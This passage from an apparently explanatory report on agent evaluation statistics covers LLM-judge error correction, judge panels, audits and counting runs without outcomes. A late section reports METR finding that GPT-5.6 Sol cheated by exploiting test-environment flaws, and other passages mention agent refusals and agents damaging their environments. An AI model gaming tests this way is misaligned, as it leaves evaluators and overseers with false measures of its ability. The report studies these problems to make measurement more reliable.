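- Judges passed 12.4% of failures on tasks that no other agent had solved, but 23% to 26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved. Weaker agents fail more of these solvable tasks, so more of their failures get through.
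- On the same task, judges were more likely to pass a failure by a stronger agent.

The evidence for the first pattern weakens after adjustment for agent and benchmark. The association remained positive for all 15 evaluators but was statistically distinguishable from zero for only four. Neither pattern establishes a cause, but together they make it hard to predict whether the judge will mistake a new agent's failures for successes more or less often.

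Most of these judges are old. Newer ones may handle long runs better, though the Claude and GPT judges that Subramanian tested still missed at least a third of the successes.

Judge errors do not always change how agents rank. In *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents working in several languages, the agents ranked in the same order under three judge models and a human reference. The three judges agreed with one another on 94.1% of the items. However, only two of the benchmark's seven evaluation functions, those for emails and notes, used a judge.

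### A simulation with four agents

Ameur and colleagues tested the shared correction on four agents in a semi-synthetic benchmark, which combines features of real data with simulated outcomes. They gave the correction the judge's exact error rates for the labelled runs, so no failure could be due to having too few labels.

| Result over 250 repetitions | Shared correction | Random audit of each agent |
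|---|---|---|
| Average absolute error | 16.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Largest bias for any agent | 24.5 points | under 0.3 points |
| 95% intervals that contained the true rate | 1.6% | 93.9% |

The shared correction never put all four agents in the right order. The audited estimates did so with high probability.

A simulation like this can prove that the shared correction can fail badly even when the judge's average error rates are known exactly, but it cannot show how often that happens in practice. This is because the size of the bias depends on how different the researchers made the agents and how much they let the judge's accuracy vary. The audit's low bias depends less on such choices, since random selection guarantees it whatever the judge's errors are. Ameur and colleagues say tests with real agents and live judges are still needed.

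### Comparisons with the wrong sign

Fiedler found the same problem in real data, though with exam answers instead of agent runs. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions, and two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, assessed the reasoning without seeing the final answer. Fiedler estimated the judges' error rates from Qwen's answers alone and applied them to both models, as a company might when it has labels only for its existing model. He also corrected each model's score with that model's own labels, using PPI++ and the same total number of labels.

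| Subject and judge | Gemma's true lead | Uncorrected verdicts | Shared correction | Separate PPI++ corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 points | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 points | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 points | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | +0.3 points | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

In all four comparisons, the 95% interval from the shared correction lay entirely below zero, so an evaluator would have confidently concluded that Qwen was better. In biology, the correction raised the error of the raw verdicts from 17.5 to 37.8 points with Mistral Large and from 16.3 to 26.6 with Gemma 4.

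The bias formula explains most of the error for biology. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. With these figures, the formula predicts that the shared correction will underestimate Gemma's accuracy by about 46 points. The actual estimate was 52 points too low, at 24% when Gemma's accuracy was 77%.

The maths results show that a check for equal error rates can give false reassurance. For both judges, the difference between the two models in sensitivity + specificity − 1 was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction put one model clearly ahead when the two were practically tied.

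Separate corrections worked well in maths. In biology they identified the winner correctly but overstated its lead by about 9 or 10 points. Fiedler advises evaluators to weaken their claims when a judge is this poor, rather than look for the method with the most favourable result.

### Error rates for each type of run

If run length explains the judge's errors, an evaluator can measure sensitivity and specificity separately for short and long runs, then apply the correction within each group. In this version of the example, 540 of B's 900 runs are short and 360 are long, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 in both groups.

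| Agent B's runs | Runs | Judge passes | Specificity | Corrected number of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 540 | 414 | 0.9 | 450 |
| Long | 360 | 216 | 0.5 | 90 |
| Total | 900 | 630 | | 540 |

The total equals the true success rate of 60% and requires no labels from B. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly extends its estimation method to judges whose accuracy varies between kinds of output.

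The number of labels needed grows quickly when more than run length matters. Ameur and colleagues divided simulated runs into 48 groups, one for each combination of four lengths, four task families and three levels of tool use. They required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures in each group.

| Labelled runs | Share of the agent's runs in groups with enough labels | Average error of the estimate |
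|---|---|---|
| 600 | 20.9% | 18.8 points |
| 1,200 | 42.1% | 15.8 points |
| 2,400 | 64.3% | 11.9 points |
| 4,800 | 80.5% | 7.7 points |

The method used overall error rates for groups with too few labels. A random audit of 12% of the agent's own runs had an average error of only 1.8 to 2.0 points. Ameur and colleagues do not state how many runs this was, so the labeling the two approaches require cannot be compared directly.

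The method assumes that, within a group, the judge errs equally often on every agent. More labels do not help if the groups omit whatever misleads the judge. Even on the same task, judges are more likely to pass a failed run if it comes from a stronger agent, which suggests that grouping by task alone would not be enough.

### Panels of judges

Using several judges can, in theory, make human labels unnecessary. With three judges, an evaluator can calculate seven independent figures from how often each one passes a run and how often they agree. That matches the number of unknowns, which are the success rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. Two judges are not enough, because they give only three figures for five unknowns. Ameur and colleagues show that the three-judge case has a unique solution if each judge does better than chance and the judges' errors are independent among runs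 of the same type and outcome.

But judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, k judges carry as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9% of the time. The best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel on every dataset, and better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

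Other panels show similar losses. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a prompt. The panel still outperformed each of its members. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

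These three studies did not use agent runs, but the earlier analysis of *AgentRewardBench* that Ameur and colleagues cite also found strongly dependent errors. In one of their simulations, treating three dependent judges as independent gave an estimated success rate of 50.2% when the true rate was 52.5%. Allowing for the dependence widened the estimate to a range of 41.3% to 59.7%. An evaluator can't learn from the three judges' verdicts how much dependence to allow for, and needs human labels or other outside evidence.

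Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict can increase the bias. Suppose a judge correctly labels 80% of short failed runs and 40% of long ones, with independent errors on each attempt. A majority of three attempts is correct about 90% of the time on short runs and 35% on long ones. The gap grows from 40 points to about 54, which increases the error from using one specificity for agents whose failed runs differ in length.

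### A range for unlabelled types of run

An evaluator may have labels for short runs and none for long ones. Ameur and colleagues recommend correcting the success rate for the types of run that have labels and allowing the rate for the other types to be anything from 0% to 100%.

In one example, successes in the labelled types amount to 44.5% of all the agent's runs, and types without usable labels make up another 20% of runs. The overall success rate would be 44.5% if all of those runs failed and 64.5% if they all succeeded. The true rate was 52.5%. Applying what the evaluator had learned from short runs to the rest gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is below the lowest possible value.

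Outside knowledge can narrow the range. If the evaluator could justify a success rate between 20% and 60% for the unlabelled types, the overall rate would lie between 48.5% and 56.5%. Without such knowledge, more runs of the same kind won't narrow the range, because its width comes from the missing labels.

When agents' success rates are known only as ranges, an evaluator can rank one agent above another only if the first agent's lowest possible rate exceeds the second's highest. Ranking agents by the midpoints of their ranges is unreliable. In a simulation where the midpoints were off by 2.5 points in alternating directions, these rankings never matched the true order in 1,000 attempts.

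### A small audit for each agent

Auditing a random sample of each agent's runs avoids the assumption that error rates carry over from one agent to another. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment. Its judge correctly cleared 65.4% of the acceptable runs in an existing labelled dataset, but 90.5% of those in a weighted random sample of the benchmark's own runs. If the judge flagged 30% of an agent's runs and missed no violations, correcting for false alarms would give an impossible violation rate of −7% with the first figure and 23% with the second.

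Some of that difference may come from disputed labels. Eight of the judge's nine false alarms in the existing dataset were runs that one or two of the five human annotators had also flagged.

For agent B, auditing 90 runs and applying PPI++ would give an estimate with a standard error of 4.4 points, while the shared correction is off by 11.4 points however many runs the judge scores. The shared correction could still be more accurate for an agent that resembles A. If the judge's sensitivity is the same as on A, the correction's bias for an agent with a 60% success rate stays below 4.4 points as long as the judge's specificity is within about eight points of its value on A.

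The evaluator needs labelled failures from agent B to check whether that holds. A sample of 90 of B's runs would contain about 36 failures, enough to estimate specificity with a standard error of about eight points. An audit large enough to show that reuse is safe would therefore also be large enough to estimate the success rate directly. Fiedler likewise concludes that part of the saving from shared error rates cannot be achieved in many settings.

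Small audits still can't reliably distinguish agents with similar success rates. With 90 audited runs each, the estimated difference between A and B has a standard error of 5.7 points, which is larger than a five-point gap between agents. If both agents attempt the same tasks, auditing the same tasks for each can reduce this error, because an unusually hard sample of tasks then lowers both estimates rather than only one.

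## How to count runs without an outcome

Suppose an evaluator planned 1,000 airline runs, but only 900 have an outcome. A checker scored those 900 and found 540 successes, and neither a judge nor an audit can recover what happened in the other 100. The success rate is 54% if the evaluator counts the missing runs as failures and 60% if they are left out. The choice should depend on why the outcomes are missing.

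### Causes of missing outcomes

Whatever causes outcomes to go missing can make one agent lose more of them than another under the same conditions. It can also affect runs that were unusually likely to fail, so the remaining runs are no longer a fair sample.

| Cause | Does it depend on the agent? | Is it related to likely success? |
|---|---|---|
| Fault before the agent starts | Rarely | Rarely, unless hard tasks need fragile environments |
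| Provider or sandbox crash | Partly, since slow agents are exposed for longer | Often, through the length of the run |
| Time or budget limit | Yes | Strongly |
| Refusal | Yes | Yes, since the agent leaves the task undone |
| Damage by the agent | Yes | Strongly |
| Checker failure | Sometimes, if the agent's work makes the checker crash | Sometimes |
| Lost log or result file | Sometimes, since agent programs keep different records | Usually little |
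| Run voided for breaking the rules | Yes | Probably, if agents cheat most where honest work is hard |

These causes can be hard to tell apart. A sandbox that runs out of memory looks like an infrastructure fault, but the agent may have chosen a wasteful method. *Benchmarks as Software* found Terminal-Bench tasks on which the agent, or even the benchmark's reference solution, reached the memory or disk limit.

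Time limits affect agents unevenly. On the repaired version of Terminal-Bench, more than half of the failed trials ended at the time limit. The share was 18% for agents run through Gemini CLI and 68% for those run through Claude Code.

*SpatialBench*, which tests the analysis of biological data, allowed agents up to 100 steps. All 119 runs that reached this limit came from two Grok models, and all 119 failed. Leaving these runs out would raise the two models' combined success rate from about 24% to about 27%, about the same as that of GPT-5.1, which never reached the limit.

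A refusal, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal of the code reviews in OverclaimBench, is also the agent's own behavior. Refusing counts as a success only on tasks that the agent should refuse.

Checkers sometimes fail because of what the agent produced. In *WingBench* (2026), agents search for better wing designs, and a simulation tests each design at three speeds. An audit of 3,845 evaluations found that 31.9% had a failed simulation at one or more speeds. About half of the failed simulations timed out, and the rest had execution or infrastructure faults. Overall, 20.8% of simulations failed. If these failures were independent, about 50% of evaluations would have contained at least one. The failures therefore cluster within evaluations, perhaps because some designs are hard to simulate or because all three simulations ran on the same faulty machine.

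A faulty checker can also return a score that looks valid. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a checker that changed the environment while grading it, which raised the recorded success rate from 65.5% to 94.3%. Scoring the same run twice exposes this kind of fault. The researchers corrected the scores without new runs by replaying the agents' recorded actions and grading the results again. The correction lowered each agent's rate by 24 to 34 percentage points and changed the ranking of the best agents.

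Missing records can be easy to overlook. In *The Organization of Inference* (2026), one of 720 coding runs had no outcome but shared its identifier with a run that had a larger budget and a recorded outcome. Matching the records by identifier alone would have wrongly given the first run the second run's outcome. *HexaShell* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, used the benchmark's log to recover one success that had no result file. An evaluator who recovers successes this way also has to search the logs just as thoroughly for missing failures.

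### Counting missing runs as failures

Counting missing runs as failures makes sense when an evaluator wants to know how often customers get a successful result. It also gives every agent the same denominator and prevents the evaluator from excluding inconvenient failures by calling them infrastructure faults.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to compare 18 combinations of a model and an agent program. Each combination attempted 87 tasks three times with written guidance and three times without it, for a total of 9,396 runs. The researchers reran attempts that had no score or had hit a provider's rate limit. They kept a timeout only if no valid run could replace it, and counted it as a failure.

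In the final set, 78 runs (0.8%) still had no score and counted as zero. A command had exceeded its time limit in 72 of them, the agent had exceeded its own limit in five, and the checker had failed in one.

About 51 of the 78 unscored runs belonged to one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no score in 9.8% of its runs. It succeeded in 38.3% of all its runs and ranked 12th among the 18 combinations. If unscored runs were excluded for every combination, its success rate would be 38.3/90.2, or 42.5%, and it would rank eighth. Counting unscored runs as failures is reasonable here because nearly all of them had hit some time limit, but the rule affects this model much more than one would expect from the overall unscored rate of 0.8%.

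*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) also keeps such runs in the denominator. It compares two agent programs, and the tests for the same five Terminal-Bench tasks timed out for both programs at every setting. Counting these runs as failures lowers both success rates but doesn't change the difference between the programs.

Counting runs without an outcome as failures is unfair when the cause has nothing to do with the agent. If a provider drops 10% of connections at random, an agent that would have succeeded in 60% of its runs gets a success rate of 54%. A company could reject the better model because its provider dropped more connections during the test.

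Runs that time out can also succeed, as 11.8% of Terminal-Bench's graded timeouts did. If all 100 missing airline runs were timeouts and passed at the same rate, they would add about 12 successes and bring the success rate to 55.2%. Evaluators should therefore run the checker after a timeout whenever the final state still exists.

Counting unfinished work as a failure also makes the success rate partly a measure of speed. According to *Benchmarks as Software*, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher on Terminal-Bench with the agent program Codex than with Terminus-2. Most of this gap disappeared when both had up to 32 times the standard time limit. The standard limit is appropriate for a company with a similar deadline, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model can do the tasks at all should also test a longer one.

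### Leaving out infrastructure faults

If a connection drops before the airline agent has issued a refund, the run provides little evidence about whether the agent can issue refunds. When such faults occur at random, the remaining runs give an unbiased estimate of the success rate.

*SkillBuffBench* (2026) excludes failures of the API, network, licences, dependencies or test software if they are unrelated to the agent's ability. *Group of Skills* (Zeng, Huo and colleagues, 2026) also excludes infrastructure failures but counts timeouts as failures. It excluded only eight of the 1,566 attempted runs in one set, so excluding them could hardly affect the success rate.

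The rule matters much more when faults are common. *Benchmarks as Software*, for example, excluded roughly 27% of the Terminal-Bench trials. If an agent passed 60% of the remaining trials, its success rate across all trials could have been from 44% to 71% without the faults, depending on how the excluded trials would have ended.

Reaching a budget limit does not count as an infrastructure fault, because stuck agents reach it more often. On three of the four tasks in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, every run finished within the budget under some combinations of settings, and none did under others. If unfinished runs were excluded, the combinations with no finished runs would have no success rate to compare.

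Evaluators also have to decide which failures the infrastructure caused. If they do this after seeing the results, they may investigate an agent's surprising failures more closely than its surprising successes, and so find more reasons to exclude the failures. *ETA* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, requires evaluators to set the exclusion rules and the denominator before they see any results. A run is invalid if, for example, the environment does not start, a required service is unavailable or the software loads the wrong task. Running out of time or tool calls in a working environment counts as a failure.

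When comparing two versions of an agent on the same task, *ETA* also treats both runs as invalid if a fault may have affected either one. Otherwise one version could lose its attempts at the hardest tasks while the other kept them.

### When reruns are fair

Rerunning a lost attempt produces an actual outcome, so there is no need to assume one. This is safest when the fault occurs before the agent has done anything, because the agent's ability can't have caused the fault.

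Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, follow this principle in tests where agents repair servers, networks and storage systems. They rerun an attempt without scoring it only if the environment or the agent failed to start, and every attempt in which the agent could act counts. The checker runs even after a timeout or an abnormal exit. An agent that disables a network connection loses points for the damage. If the environment is too damaged for the checker to run, the attempt scores zero, so an agent can't get another attempt by breaking its environment.

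*SWE-Residual* (2026) also reruns attempts interrupted by a network, model provider or container failure. Each new attempt starts from a fresh copy of the same initial state. If only the checker failed, the researchers rerun it on the saved final state where possible, instead of repeating the agent's work.

Repeating a single action is riskier than repeating a whole run in a fresh environment. If the connection drops just after the airline agent requests a refund, sending the request again could pay the customer twice. *From Evidence to Action* retries temporary connection errors but never automatically repeats an action with consequences.

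Rerunning interrupted attempts can favour an agent that struggles for a long time before it fails. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that, on the same task, an agent that struggles usually runs longer than one that quickly finds a solution, so it has more time to hit a server failure or a usage limit. Replacing only the interrupted runs therefore discards more of the attempts that were going badly than of those going well.

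Suppose an agent attempts one task many times. In half of its attempts it succeeds within an hour, and in the other half it works for five hours and fails. Each hour carries a 5% risk of interruption. A successful attempt then finishes 95% of the time and a failing one 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the time. If the evaluator reruns every interrupted attempt until it finishes, the measured success rate is

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.77) = 55%,

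although the true rate is 50%. Leaving out the interrupted attempts would give the same 55%. For an agent that gives up quickly but needs five hours to succeed, the measured rate would be 45%.

Agents in the study play games in blocks of 25. The study's remedy is to discard the whole block and rerun all 25 games if one playthrough suffers an unrecoverable technical failure. This stops an evaluator from choosing which results to keep, but it doesn't remove the bias from interruptions, because a block with many long playthroughs is less likely to be completed than one with short playthroughs. In the example, if interruptions occur independently, each attempt in a completed block still has a 55% chance of being a success. The researchers had to restart only one block, after a computer rebooted, so the effect on their results was probably small.

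The same researchers avoid the problem by resuming interrupted runs from a saved state whenever they can. If the risk of interruption is known, the evaluator can also weight each finished run by the inverse of its chance of finishing, as in an audit with unequal selection rates. In the example, weighting short runs by 1/0.95 and long ones by 1/0.77 restores the true 50%.

Reports should disclose the number of reruns. *HexaShell*, for instance, states that its first test with a library of stored skills needed 17 restarts.

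### The range without assumptions

An evaluator can also report every success rate that the missing outcomes allow. Let N be the number of planned runs, s the number of known successes and m the number of runs without a score. If a share u of the missing runs would have succeeded, the success rate is

(s + u × m) / N.

Since u is between 0 and 1, the rate is between s/N and (s + m)/N. For the airline agent, this worst-case range is 540/1,000 to 640/1,000, or 54% to 64%. Leaving out the missing runs amounts to assuming they would have succeeded as often as the scored ones, so that u is 60%.

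The range is m/N wide, the share of planned runs without a score. This width equals 1 minus the scoring coverage and is 10 percentage points here. Planning ten times as many runs wouldn't narrow the range if one in ten still ended without a score.

| Set of runs | Share without a score | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Additional experiments in *From Evidence to Action* | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
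| One set of runs by Zeng and colleagues | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| All runs by Li and colleagues | 0.8% | 0.8 points |
| Their runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.8% | 9.8 points |
| Terminal-Bench trials in *Benchmarks as Software* | about 27% | about 27 points |

The range describes how often the agent would have succeeded if nothing had prevented a score. An evaluator who wants to know how many customers received a refund needs the range only for runs whose result is unknown. If the evaluator knows that a crash left the customer without a refund, u is zero for that run.

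The range also leaves out chance variation. To estimate the agent's success rate on future requests, the evaluator can calculate an ordinary 95% confidence interval at each end of the range, then use the lower limit of the bottom interval and the upper limit of the top one. With 1,000 independent runs, this gives about 51% to 67%.

*The Organization of Inference* counted the one coding run without an outcome first as a failure and then as a success, following a plan made in advance. In that run, the agent had requested a tool that the rules did not allow at that point, and repeated attempts had not resolved the problem. The estimated effect differed by 1/240, or 0.42 percentage points, between the two counts.

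### The assumption that reverses a ranking

Suppose a second airline agent has a score for all 1,000 of its planned runs and succeeded in 570.

| Treatment of missing runs | First agent | Second agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 54% | 57% | Second |
| Leave out | 60% | 57% | First |
| Make no assumption | 54% to 64% | 57% | Undecided |

A sensitivity analysis varies the assumption about the missing runs to find where the conclusion changes. If u is the success rate among the first agent's 100 missing runs, the two agents are equal when 540 + 100 × u = 570, which gives u = 30%. The first agent is better if more than 30 of those runs would have succeeded, and worse if fewer would have.

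The evaluator can then ask whether 30% is plausible. If random connection failures caused the missing runs, their success rate would probably have been near 60%, which favours the first agent. If the runs were all timeouts that passed as rarely as those in Terminal-Bench, the second agent would be better. If the missing runs are a mixture of the two, the second agent moves ahead when more than about 62 of the 100 are timeouts. Timeouts on airline tasks may not pass at the Terminal-Bench rate, but even a rough count of causes is more useful for ranking the agents than the total number of missing runs.

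Chance variation makes the comparison even less certain. The difference between the two success rates has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The first agent would have a statistically significant lead only if at least 73 of its 100 missing runs had succeeded. The second agent can't have a significant lead, because it would be only three points ahead even if all 100 of those runs had failed.

If both agents have missing runs, the difference between their success rates can be as low as the first agent's lowest possible rate minus the second's highest, and as high as the first's highest minus the second's lowest. The width of this range is the sum of the two agents' shares of missing runs.

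*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) applied such an analysis to 270 comparisons of methods for predicting people's survey answers with language models. Some of the predictions were missing or invalid. In the main analysis, 117 comparisons had intervals that excluded zero, which indicates a real difference. When the researchers allowed each missing prediction to be anything from perfect to completely wrong, 15 of those 117 intervals no longer excluded zero. The other 102 still excluded zero whatever the missing predictions might have been.

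### Three treatments of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

When an agent breaks the rules during a run, the evaluator can see what it did but not whether it could have done the task honestly. In June 2026, METR reported how much this can matter in an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR defines cheating as exploiting flaws in the test environment or using methods the task does not allow. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of agent program.

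| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A company that assigns a task would count a cheating run as a failure, because it has no use for a dishonest solution. A researcher who wants to know what the model can do may leave the run out, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task properly. Counting cheating as success is the hardest to defend, because the score then partly measures how easy the tests are to exploit. However, this treatment does show how high the estimate could go if the model could have solved every such task honestly.

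The first and last rows therefore work like a worst-case range, but only for the cheating that METR detected. If some cheating went unnoticed, those runs count as successes in every row, and even 11.3 hours could be too high.

Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several especially informative long tasks. If a model already solves nearly every one-hour task, another one-hour success adds little information about its time horizon. The estimate depends mostly on tasks near the length at which the model starts to fail. A hypothetical set of 40 runs shows the effect of cheating concentrated in those tasks.

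| Task length | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 hours | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 64 hours | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls from 80% on 4-hour tasks to 20% on 16-hour tasks. It crosses 50% at about 8 hours if it falls evenly each time the task length doubles. If the evaluator leaves out the cheating runs, the success rate at 16 hours is 50%, but only four runs remain at that length and none at 64 hours, so a fitted curve would have almost no data on how quickly success declines on longer tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate never falls below 80%, so the time horizon is longer than the longest task.

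METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It still believes that the model's abilities in software and research are not significantly beyond the state of the art. It bases this judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

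How these runs are counted also affects comparisons with other models. Transformer notes that an estimate of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 71 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

An evaluator could reduce the uncertainty by closing the loopholes and testing the model again. It should repeat all attempts at the repaired tasks, because replacing only the cheating runs would give the model a second chance on the attempts where it may have been stuck. It should also keep the instructions the same, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how often a model cheats.

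### A table of planned and scored runs

If a report shows where runs were lost, readers can apply their own rule for counting them. *From Evidence to Action* distinguishes the success rate over scored runs from the rate over all planned runs. In its main evaluation, every planned run had a score, so the two rates were equal. The following table gives the same information for the two airline agents, with a hypothetical breakdown of the first agent's 100 missing runs.

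| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Planned runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Setup failed before the agent started | 15 | 0 |
| **Started runs** | 985 | 1,000 |
| Provider or sandbox crashed | 25 | 0 |
| Time ran out and the final state was lost | 40 | 0 |
| **Finished runs** | 920 | 1,000 |
| Checker failed, final state saved | 12 | 0 |
| Result lost | 8 | 0 |
| **Scored runs** | 900 | 1,000 |
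| Scoring coverage | 90% | 100% |
| Successes | 540 | 570 |
| Success rate, scored runs only | 60% | 57% |
| Success rate, missing runs as failures | 54% | 57% |
| Worst-case range | 54% to 64% | 57% |

Refusals should count as scored failures unless refusing was correct, and so should runs in which the agent caused damage. Runs that the evaluator voided for rule-breaking should have their own row, and so should reruns.

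The table also shows that the evaluator can still obtain 27 of the missing outcomes by rerunning the 15 attempts that never started and applying a repaired checker to the 12 saved final states. If 16 of these 27 runs succeed, the first agent has 556 successes in 927 scored runs, and its worst-case range narrows to between 55.6% and 62.9%. It would then match the second agent if 14 of the remaining 73 runs (19%) had succeeded, compared with 30% of the missing runs before.

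Of those 73 runs, 40 had reached the time limit. If 12% of those 40 and 60% of the other 33 would have succeeded, the first agent's success rate would be about 58%. That is one percentage point above the second agent's rate, a difference that chance could easily produce.
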